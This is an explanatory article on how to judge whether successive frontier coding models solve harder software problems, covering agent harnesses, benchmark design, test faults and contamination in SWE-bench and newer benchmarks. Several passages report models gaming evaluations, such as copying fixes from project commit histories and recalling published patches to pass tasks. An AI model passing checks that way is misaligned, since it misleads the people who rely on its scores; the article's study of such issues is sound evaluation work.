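# How to tell whether a new frontier AI model solves harder software problems or is only more fluent, faster or cheaper

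## What can improve when a model gets a new version

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models that the public can use at a given time. The term refers to a model's rank rather than a separate kind of technology. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), a review of OpenAI's models, uses the term this way. Developers replace these models quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 at the beginning of September and Fable 5.2 on November 9, and presented each new model as better than the last.

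For someone who uses a frontier model to write software, a new version can be better in several ways. It may fix bugs that the old one never fixed. It may fix the same bugs more reliably, faster or for less money. Or it may fix the same number of bugs as before and write a more fluent report about them. A company deciding whether to pay for the upgrade needs to know which of these has happened, and so does anyone trying to judge how fast AI is improving.

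A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets by training. It takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word, and developers charge by the token. A model version is one release in a line of models, and the natural comparison is with the previous release. Anthropic states in its developer documentation that, from the 4.6 generation of Claude onward, it does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name; an updated model gets a new name. A tester can therefore give the same task to two such versions and know that neither has changed between tests.

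### How a coding agent works

A model on its own only produces text. To change a program, it needs a harness (also called a "scaffold"), the software that gives it tools, manages its context and runs it as an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of the agent's working folder. The model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists files. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

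Suppose a program misreads dates in leap years. The model might ask to see the relevant file, request an edit, run the project's tests, read an error message and edit again. The loop ends when the model sends a message without asking for another tool, whether or not the bug is fixed, so the model can end with a confident message while the code is still broken.

The prompt grows with every round, and a single request can involve hundreds of tool calls. Each model has a context window, which is the maximum number of input and output tokens combined for one query. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Choices like this are part of the harness, but they affect whether the work succeeds, and developers often change the harness and the model at once. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it also updated the Codex harness. It said the two together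 completed tasks on Mind2Web, a test of using websites, 1.9 times as fast as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear how much of that gain came from the model. Afridi and colleagues think the problem is general, because the model is hard to separate from the deployed system once tools, the interface and the routing of requests between models all shape the result.

Results also depend on the reasoning effort the user chooses, a setting for how much a model may think before and while it acts. Fable 5.2 has five levels, from low to max. A higher level means more thinking, more tokens and longer waits. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's developer guide, warns that the amount of thinking at each level can differ between models, so running two versions at "high" may not be an equal comparison.

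### How a benchmark grades the result

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common grading method. In a typical coding benchmark, each task is a copy of a software project with a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. The agent works on the copy until it stops. The grader then checks the changed code with hidden tests, which are automated checks the model does not see. For the leap-year bug, one hidden test might give the program February 29 and check its answer, while others confirm that ordinary dates still work. Grading is usually all or nothing, and the model's explanation of its work earns no credit.

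The pass rate, which is the number headlines usually report, is the share of attempts at a benchmark's tasks that the grader accepts. Even when the tests are sound, contamination and saturation can make it less informative. Contamination means that a model's training data included the benchmark's tasks or answers, which lets the model score well on them. Saturation means that top models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them.

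### Six kinds of improvement

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures reach, reliability and token efficiency across successive model versions. Reach is the share of tasks a model can solve at all. Because a model may get a right answer once by chance, the paper counts a task as within reach only when at least two independent attempts succeed. Reliability is how often a model solves a task within its reach. Token efficiency is how few tokens it needs to do so.

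Price is what the developer charges per token, and the developer can lower it without changing what the model can do. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than the $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. If the new version used a quarter more tokens on the same job, the job would cost the same as before. Because failed attempts also cost money, the cost per solved task is more useful than the price per token. It is the total spending on all attempts divided by the number of tasks solved. For example, an agent that tries ten tasks once each, at $3 a try, and solves six of them costs $5 per solved task.

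Speed can mean how fast a model generates tokens or how long it takes to finish a task, and one may improve while the other gets worse. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 produces output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1. Yet O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, relays measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which the model earned the top score but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. It wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median competitor. Anthropic also sells a "fast mode" that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price, without promising better code.

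Fluency is how clear, confident and pleasing the output is to read, whether or not it is correct. It is valuable because engineers reviewing an agent's work prefer a clear account of it. But hidden tests do not measure fluency, and readers can easily mistake a well-written report for evidence of a correct repair.

### Why announcements and users run these together

Developers have commercial reasons to improve several things at once. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that a more intelligent model is no longer enough to satisfy customers, and that the launch of Fable 5.1 could set a pattern for later releases. Anthropic kept the model's base price the same but charged 75% less for material the model had already processed, and it added safeguards for business users.

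The announcements describe all these improvements together. The opening paragraphs of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) report "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", clearer communication, faster output and a lower price. Only the migrations are a claim about solving harder problems. In a single sentence, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises both better results on demanding tasks and fewer output tokens. Customer praise can be vaguer. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* quotes a research executive at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, as finding that the model had improved testing "right out of the box". He mentions videos that are easier to follow and reports that are clearer and more concise, which are improvements in fluency. Press coverage loses most of these distinctions. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big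 gains in coding and robotics*, sums up the release as "faster, cheaper, and better at coding, robotics, and science".

Users also mix different qualities together when they complain. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17, 2026, and Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports the company's figure that Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on a benchmark of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists early testers' complaints about unproductive loops, tasks that the model declared finished too early, and confusing replies. A loop wastes tokens and a premature finish leaves the task unsolved, but a confusing reply may accompany good code. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, they were not judging the version that went on sale.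 The programmer Simon Willison's launch-day note, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026), covers the price cut, the model's drawings of a pelican on a bicycle, its benchmark standing and complaints about its communication style, all within a page.

In *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026), a blog post with data from head-to-head contests between coding agents, micjm offered an explanation for the poor reception. The new models used fewer reasoning and output tokens per task than their predecessors, and micjm inferred that OpenAI had tuned them to save money. That may be right, but a model could use fewer tokens because it works more efficiently or because it gives up sooner. To tell which, one also needs to know which tasks it solved.

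### Ten tasks and three successors

A single score can leave out a lot, as an invented example shows. The old version of a model gets five attempts at each of a benchmark's ten tasks. It solves four tasks every time, solves two tasks three times each, and never solves the other four. That makes 20 + 6 = 26 successes in 50 attempts, a pass rate of 52%. Three possible successors, A, B and C, each score 60%.

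| Version | Tasks 1–4 | Tasks 5–6 | Task 7 | Tasks 8–10 | Pass rate | Tasks within reach | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5/5 each | 3/5 each | 0/5 | 0/5 each | 26/50 (52%) | 6 | 26/30 (87%) |
| A | 5/5 each | 3/5 each | 4/5 | 0/5 each | 30/50 (60%) | 7 | 30/35 (86%) |
| B | 5/5 each | 5/5 each | 0/5 | 0/5 each | 30/50 (60%) | 6 | 30/30 (100%) |
| C | 5/5 each | 5/5 each | 0/5 | 0/5 each | 30/50 (60%) | 6 | 30/30 (100%) |

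Successor A solves one task that the old version could not solve at all, so its reach has grown from six tasks to seven. It does exactly as well as before on the original six, but its reliability has fallen by a point because it solves the new task only four times out of five, which lowers the average. Successor B solves no new tasks, but it no longer fails at two that the old version already solved more often than not.

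Successor C has the same row as B, so even the task-by-task results can't distinguish them. Suppose the tester stops every attempt at one million tokens, and the old version's four failures on tasks 5 and 6 all hit this limit while the agent was still making progress. C works the same way as the old version but uses fewer tokens, so it finishes within the limit. The tester can tell B from C by raising the limit and rerunning the old version. If the new version is C, and its only advantage is efficiency, the old version will now finish those four attempts and also score 60%. If the new version is B, the old one will make the same mistakes even with more tokens and stay at 52%.

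A model that solves a task 60% of the time will still pass five attempts in a row about one time in thirteen (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08), so a move from 3/5 to 5/5 on one task is weak evidence of improvement. The chance of both tasks doing so by luck is much lower, about one in 165, but a few such runs will still turn up on a benchmark with hundreds of tasks.

### Three meanings of "harder"

Of the three successors, only A solves a problem that its predecessor could not. Whether that problem is *harder* depends on what the word means, and researchers use it in three ways.

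A task may count as hard because few models solve it. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, rate difficulty by the median solve rate across the models they tested. This rate is easy to compute from the results, but it depends on which models are included. A task that most models fail one year may be routine for the next year's models, and a task with a faulty hidden test will always look hard.

Task difficulty can also be measured by how long people take. Researchers estimate how long a skilled person would need for each task and look for the length at which a model begins to fail. The model's time horizon is the task length, in skilled human working time, at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. Human working time has the considerable advantage of not changing with each new release, but it is an imperfect guide to difficulty. A model might easily rename a function in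 400 files, which could take a person an afternoon, yet fail to find a bug that an expert would spot in ten minutes.

Finally, a task becomes harder when the standard for accepting the code is higher. Code can pass every hidden test and still be repetitive, badly organised or inconsistent with the rest of the project. A stricter standard is that the code must be mergeable, meaning that the project's maintainers would accept it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which grades by tests, and 29.3% on FrontierCode, which applies the standards of production software. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the stricter standard may not explain the whole gap, but the FrontierCode score shows much more room for improvement than the SWE-Bench Pro score does.

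Evidence of what a new version has improved comes from benchmarks, controlled comparisons of versions, cost records, human judgement of output, customer case studies, practitioners' own tests and users' anecdotes.

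## Public coding benchmarks and why their scores can mislead

Developers announcing new models in 2024 and 2025 usually reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source software. It is one of three SWE-bench benchmarks that have served as the main public measures of coding models. Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023, OpenAI published the Verified subset in August 2024, and the data company Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. OpenAI promoted Verified and then Pro, but had abandoned both by July 2026. Its two audits show many of the ways a score can misrepresent a model's ability.

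### How an old bug fix becomes a task

In open-source projects, users describe problems in public posts called issues. A contributor then proposes a code change, called a pull request, often with new tests, and the project's maintainers discuss and accept it. Researchers built SWE-bench from issues in 12 projects written in Python and the pull requests that resolved them. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix.

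Some of the hidden tests fail on the old code and pass once someone fixes the issue, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes. The rest pass before and after the fix, and the model's code must pass all the hidden tests. Engineers call the contributor's original fix the gold patch.

Collecting hundreds of realistic tasks this way takes little work, because the problems, solutions and tests already exist. But the issue was written for people who knew the project, and the contributor wrote the tests to check one particular solution, so neither was designed to evaluate someone new to the project.

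In August 2024 the best agents solved 20% of SWE-bench, and OpenAI argued that this score understated their ability. Some tests rejected correct fixes, some issues were too vague to act on, and some test results depended on the operating system or Python version. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

By November 2025 Verified was close to saturation. VentureBeat reported 80.9% for Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.5, 77.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 77.2% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and 76.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These four leading models were within five points of each other, a gap of about 24 tasks. Progress had also slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's first audit. This could mean that the remaining tasks were too hard for the models or that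 something was wrong with the tasks.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI ran o3, one of its older models, 64 times and studied the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI judged these tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

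The 82 tasks known to be flawed make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly gave the 59.4% as the flawed share of the whole benchmark.

In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow, meaning they enforced details of the solution that the description never mentioned. One such task comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task is to make pylint's diagram tool use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The contributor who solved it wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A model could add full support for type hints and still fail because it gave its helper a different name, which would stop the test file from loading.

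In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide because they checked for behaviour that the description did not request. One task, from the mathematics library Sympy, describes a bug in a function that finds the whole numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder on division by *p*. The function omits zero from its answers when zero is a valid solution. The original pull request fixed that bug and two other issues, and its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two issues. The remaining seven tasks had assorted faults.

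OpenAI picked tasks for review that o3 tended to fail, which helped its reviewers find tests that reject good code. They were less likely to find tests that accept bad code, because a model passes tasks with such weak tests easily, and most of those tasks would never have been selected. Finding them takes a different check, such as asking maintainers to review patches that passed.

### When the model has seen the answer

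A model can sometimes pass even a narrow test if its training data included the original solution. The 12 projects' code, their release notes and the benchmark are all public, and developers train models on large amounts of public text and code.

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One was from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The hidden tests for this task use a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning before it answered, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and inferred that the code it was given might predate the addition, which it did. Knowing Django well helps a programmer write better Django code, but GPT-5.2 was drawing on release notes for a change that, in the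 setting of the task, nobody had made yet. No such notes would exist for a newly reported bug.

OpenAI then tested whether models from other companies had been exposed too. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and let it vary its approach over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much specific knowledge each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions.

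All three models could recall some of the material. Given a task's identifier and part of its description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the gold patch, including a check on missing passwords that was not in the hint. Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a contributor changed in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a deleted comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identifier to give details of the description and the exact pattern the fix introduced for valid usernames.

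These probes show that a model was exposed to tasks in training, but not how many points of its score come from memory. OpenAI published striking examples but did not publish a count of how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized. It did report evidence that models were more likely to solve problems that were in their training data. Its plausible explanation is that the gold patch contains the details that a vague description leaves out.

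Press (2026), who helped create SWE-bench, rejects the broader claim that a benchmark built from public data is invalid because models have trained on the answers. He points out that scores on these benchmarks start near zero, which would be odd if models had simply memorised the solutions. This is a good argument that exposure to the answers is not enough for success, but it is a weaker defence of later scores, since newer models may remember more of the same material than the early ones did.

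A model can also recall some solutions from memory and work out others itself. The security company Endor Labs gave Claude Fable 5 a different set of 200 security-related coding tasks and confirmed cheating on 38 of them. In almost all of those cases, the model recalled a fix that the project had already published, which no instruction in the prompt could prevent. But Fable 5 also solved four tasks that no earlier combination of model and agent had solved, and the company's checks suggested, but did not prove, that those solutions were genuine. Discarding every result because of the 38 would also discard these four, which are better evidence that the model could do something new.

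### SWE-bench Pro and its audit

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) presents the benchmark as an answer to both saturation and contamination. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Scale AI published 731 of the tasks, held back 858, and took the other 276 from the private code of startups. The public tasks come from projects with "copyleft" licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Scale AI expected AI developers to keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons.

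The tasks were also larger, with an average change of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Human experts rewrote each one as a clear problem statement with a list of requirements. Models that had scored above 70% on Verified did far worse here. OpenAI's GPT-5 led on the public tasks with 23.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 23.1%. On the startups' private code, GPT-5 scored 14.9% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8%. Some of that drop could be because the models recalled public code, but the private projects may also be harder.

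Snorkel AI calls the rewritten description of one Pro task over-specified. The task is to add Google Books as a source of book data, and the website of Snorkel AI's rival benchmark, *Senior SWE-Bench*, reprints part of the instructions. In full, they run to 6,008 characters and contain about 39 code symbols. Benchmark makers have to give enough detail for the hidden tests to be fair while still leaving the model to work out what the change requires.

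OpenAI's recommendation lasted less than five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, notes that the best score on the 731 public tasks had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The two ends of that rise are not strictly comparable. Scale AI ran GPT-5 itself, in a harness called SWE-Agent, while the 80.3% is a developer's own figure. In a table compiled from the developers' documents, R&D World (2026) credits it to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released together with Fable 5, and gives Fable 5 80.0%. (The Decoder had reported the 80.3% as Fable 5's.)

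For the new audit, an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents with access to the code then ran tests and investigated why attempts had failed, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. OpenAI counted 200 broken tasks this way, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before reading the filter's analysis. They counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public set was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

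It sorted the faults into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the solution that the prompt does not specify. These are the narrow tests of the earlier audit.
- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a model could not reasonably infer. OpenAI had previously described this fault as wide tests.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
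- Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Low coverage raises scores, while the other faults mostly lower them. The reviewers disagreed most about how common low coverage was. It was the main fault in 9.4% of all the public tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents' review.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. The retraction came in the same week as its new model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. That model trailed badly on Pro, where Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists it at 64.6%, against 80% for Fable 5 and 79.2% for Opus 5. But GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score can't explain how a model could pass more tasks than the benchmark has sound tasks, and anyone can check that arithmetic.

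### Scores above the ceiling

A model that solved every sound task in Verified and failed all 82 flawed ones would pass 418 of 500 tasks, a score of 83.6%. If the audit is right, it should be very hard for a model to score higher by writing good code from the description alone.

Several models have scored well above it. R&D World lists 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 93.9% for Mythos Preview, 95.0% for Fable 5 and 95.5% for Mythos 5. In July 2026 Anthropic reported 96.0% for Opus 5, averaged over five trials, which is equivalent to 480 of the 500 tasks. Even if Opus 5 solved all 418 sound tasks, it must also have passed at least 62, or about three quarters, of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found flawed.

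Recall is an obvious explanation when a model passes a flawed task, but a capable model can pass in other ways. OpenAI concedes that some models might guess they should create a function called `get_annotation`. A model that is good at picking up a project's conventions will guess correctly more often, and that skill is part of the job. The reviewers may also have been too pessimistic about some tasks, since a better model could still solve an "extremely difficult" one.

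The same sum for Pro uses the top score of 80.3%, which comes to 587 of the 731 public tasks. With about 30% of the tasks broken, only about 70% are sound, so at least ten points of the score must come from broken tasks. The exact number depends on whose count of broken tasks one uses:

| Reviewers | Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Minimum passes on broken tasks | Low-coverage tasks | Minimum passes on other broken tasks |
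|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents, with a researcher's final decision | 200 | 531 | 56 (7.7 points) | 30 | 26 |
| Software engineers | 249 | 482 | 105 (14.4 points) | 69 | 36 |

Low-coverage tests could explain many of these passes, because a model can pass them with half a solution and no memory of the original. If Mythos 5 passed every low-coverage task, that would account for 30 of the 56 passes on the agents' count, or 69 of the 105 on the engineers' count. The last column of the table shows the remaining passes, which came from tasks whose main fault was something other than low coverage. A mixture of recall, good guesses and mistaken labels could explain them. The real number is probably higher than the minimum, since Mythos 5 is unlikely to have solved every sound task.

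Models can also raise their scores by copying solutions, even when the tests are strong and the models haven't memorized the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its rankings before OpenAI's retraction, after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code, instead of solving the tasks.

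### How faulty tasks hide real gains and create false ones

How much flawed tasks distort a comparison between an old and a new version depends on which tasks' results change. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 16 of them flawed, which is about the same proportion as in Verified. The old version solves 76 of the 84 sound tasks and none of the flawed ones, so it scores 76%. One possible successor solves 82 sound tasks and scores 82%. A second is no better at programming than the old version, but it has memorized the answers to six flawed tasks, so it also scores 82%. A third writes correct code for all 100 tasks, but the tests reject its work on the 16 flawed ones, so it scores 84%. The third improved the most, yet it scores only two points higher than the one that improved through memorization alone.

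For example, Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on Verified and Opus 5 scored 96.0%, or 443 and 480 of the 500 tasks. The audit found 418 tasks sound and 82 flawed, so Opus 5 could have solved anywhere from 20 fewer sound tasks than Opus 4.8 to 57 more. The upper figure assumes that Opus 4.8 passed every flawed task and Opus 5 solved every sound one, and the lower figure assumes the same with the models swapped. Neither extreme is believable, and Opus 5 is probably the better programmer, but the 7.4-point gain can't establish that without the results for each task.

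SWE-bench's creators have been slower than OpenAI to call Verified saturated. When frontier models were scoring around 80%, they put the ceiling between 87% and 95%, which left considerable room for improvement. They have a fair case that scores below the ceiling still separate stronger models from weaker ones. A faulty task that two models both fail lowers their scores equally, so the gap between them stays the same. When Scale AI launched Pro, GPT-5 scored 23.3% and the much older GPT-4o scored 4.9%, a gap wide enough to show which model was stronger without an audit. Someone choosing between two small, cheap models that score 40% and 60% on Verified can still learn something from the difference, provided that both ran in the same harness and neither had unusual exposure to the answers.

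This defence no longer holds for frontier models, because Opus 5's 96.0% is above even the top of the authors' range. Anthropic nevertheless published the model's Verified and Pro scores about two weeks after OpenAI's retraction, and said that human engineers had confirmed the Verified tasks were solvable.

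## Benchmarks built from harder software work

By the autumn of 2026, several groups had built harder coding benchmarks to replace the SWE-bench family. FrontierCode requires code that a project's maintainers would accept, and Real-SWE takes its tasks from companies' private code. FrontierSWE and MirrorCode consist of tasks that can take an agent hours or days. DeepSWE and OWE-Bench use newly written tasks so that models cannot simply recall a published solution.

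### Code that a maintainer would merge

In June 2026 Cognition, the maker of Devin, released FrontierCode to test whether an agent's code is mergeable. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they look after, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria, and marked a criterion as blocking if they would refuse to merge a change that failed it. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Any other solution passes, and its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including minor ones about style and readability.

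The criteria include more than hidden tests. The agent must also write its own tests, and these must fail when the grader runs them on the original code, because a test that passes on the broken code has not detected the problem. Other checks limit which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change, and a language model judges readability. Cognition also uses a language model to adapt the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, so a correct solution should not fail because of a function's name, as it could in the pylint task from SWE-bench Verified.

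One task asks the agent to route every warning in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to standard error. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, the first line would go to the new destination and the rest would still go to standard error, so the maintainer had made routing the whole warning through the function a blocking criterion. A new version of the model that got this right would meet a higher standard on an otherwise easy problem.

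Opus 4.8 nevertheless led at the launch, scoring 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

Cognition released a harder version of FrontierCode in October. According to *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines than in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Cognition also put more weight on thoroughness, its term for requirements that an agent should infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a bug report describes a fault in one part of a program, a thorough agent also fixes the same fault in a parallel part.

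Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
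| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 10.7 points on version 1.1 to 27.8 points on version 2.0. SWE-2 is 18.9 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the newer tasks, but someone choosing a model by the older scores might have thought the two nearly equal, because the difference was only 3.3 points.

The most likely reason is that version 1.1 had too few tasks that only the strongest models could do. Tuning to the benchmark may also have contributed. Cognition had offered it to all model developers in June, and any developer who trained for its style of task would have lost some of that advantage when the tasks changed.

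Some of the widening may also be arithmetic. Suppose one agent meets each blocking criterion 97% of the time and another 94% of the time, with each criterion independent of the others. With five criteria per task, they pass 86% and 73% of tasks. With seven, they pass 81% and 65%, so the gap grows from about 13 points to 16 although neither agent has changed. The stricter grading magnifies a real but small difference in care.

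Cognition has an interest in these rankings. It sells Devin, and SWE-2 is its own model. SWE-2's fall from third place to sixth makes it hard to argue that the company designed version 2.0 to flatter itself. Still, Cognition said in June that it did not plan to publish the tasks, so outsiders have to trust its quality control. The harness is a further complication. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that models ran in several different ones, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks progress in AI.)

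No two of the eight models are successive versions of the same model, and Cognition published the table before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out. When successive versions appear, the pass rate will be more useful than the score. If a model passes a task while meeting 70% of the weighted criteria, and its successor writes tidier code that meets 90%, the score for that task rises by 20 points even though both models passed it.

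### Tasks from private company code

Scale AI took some of SWE-bench Pro's tasks from startups' private code. Specific Labs then built a whole benchmark from private code, using production software it licensed from companies. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) gives results for eight models that each tried ten tasks eight times.

In one of them, a billing service issues every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need an outside tax service to work out the rate for each buyer's address, and some charge no tax. Certain customers are exempt everywhere. The agent has to apply all these rules, keep issuing invoices when the tax service rejects an address, and report each settled sale back to that service. To do this, it has to learn how the company works, though none of the computer science is difficult.

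A model is unlikely to have memorised a solution that exists only inside one company. But outsiders can't audit Real-SWE the way OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro. Specific Labs describes Real-SWE's instructions as slightly underspecified and expects agents to find the missing details in the code. Outsiders can't check whether those details are there, and one of the main faults in SWE-bench Pro was requirements that nobody could reasonably discover.

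Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate at 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest at 16.2%. GPT-6 Astra's rate is about twice GPT-5.6 Sol's, which looks like strong evidence that the newer OpenAI model solves harder problems.

The percentages correspond to 13 successes in 80 attempts for Sol and 27 for Astra. Two tasks could account for all 14 extra successes, if Sol always failed both while Astra solved one of them eight times and the other six. Astra would then have solved two tasks that Sol never did, but a different set of ten might contain none like them. The 14 could also come from one or two extra successes on each of the ten tasks, which would largely be a gain in reliability. Looking at the eight runs of each task separately helps to tell these cases apart, but the sample is still only ten tasks.

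Astra and Sol are also separate products, which OpenAI sells at different prices. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol on the same long engineering tasks, and an attempt cost $234.63 on average with Astra and $52.12 with Sol. A company that replaces GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra is therefore moving to a more expensive product as well as a newer one, and Real-SWE can't separate the two effects. GPT-6.1 Sol would have been a better comparison. The harness may also have changed, since Specific Labs ran both models in Codex, which OpenAI updated when it launched Astra.

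### Jobs that take hours or days

An agent has little opportunity to lose track of what it is doing when it fixes a bug or adds a single feature. On a day-long job, it has to plan, notice its early mistakes and repeatedly decide what to do next. FrontierSWE, a benchmark by the company Proximal, consists of such jobs. According to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*, agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task on the first version and failed almost all of the tasks.

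The second version came out in September 2026 with 34 tasks and a 20-hour limit for each. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* lists tasks such as rebuilding the version-control program git in the language Zig, decoding speech from recordings of brain activity, and training a model to forecast the weather. Proximal runs each model five times per task, in one harness and at maximum reasoning effort.

FrontierSWE scores each attempt from 0 to 100% and reports the average as its headline figure. That average can rise because a new version does the same job better, for example by making slightly more accurate weather forecasts. The leaderboard also lists the best and worst of the five attempts, which are more informative. If the old version's best attempt at rebuilding git scored 40% and the new version's best scores 95%, the new version can do something the old one never managed in five tries. If the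 best score stays the same and the worst rises, the new version has become more reliable.

MirrorCode has a stricter standard. Epoch AI developed it with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, but it can read the documentation and run the original any number of times. To solve the task, its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. About a third of the tests are hidden, so an agent can't succeed by storing the expected answers in a table.

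The 25 programs in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* range from small utilities to programming-language interpreters. Agents have no internet access but a much larger budget than on most benchmarks. One attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

Successive Claude models show how much agents can now build and how hard it can be to tell neighbouring versions apart. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. In the announcement, quoted in Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026), Epoch AI added that the model was still making progress on a harder program, the programming language Pkl, when it reached its token limit. Two months later Epoch AI's main example for Claude Opus 4.7 was again gotree, which the model rebuilt in 14 hours for $251. The best rebuilds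 passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so gotree still counted as unsolved under the benchmark's rule.

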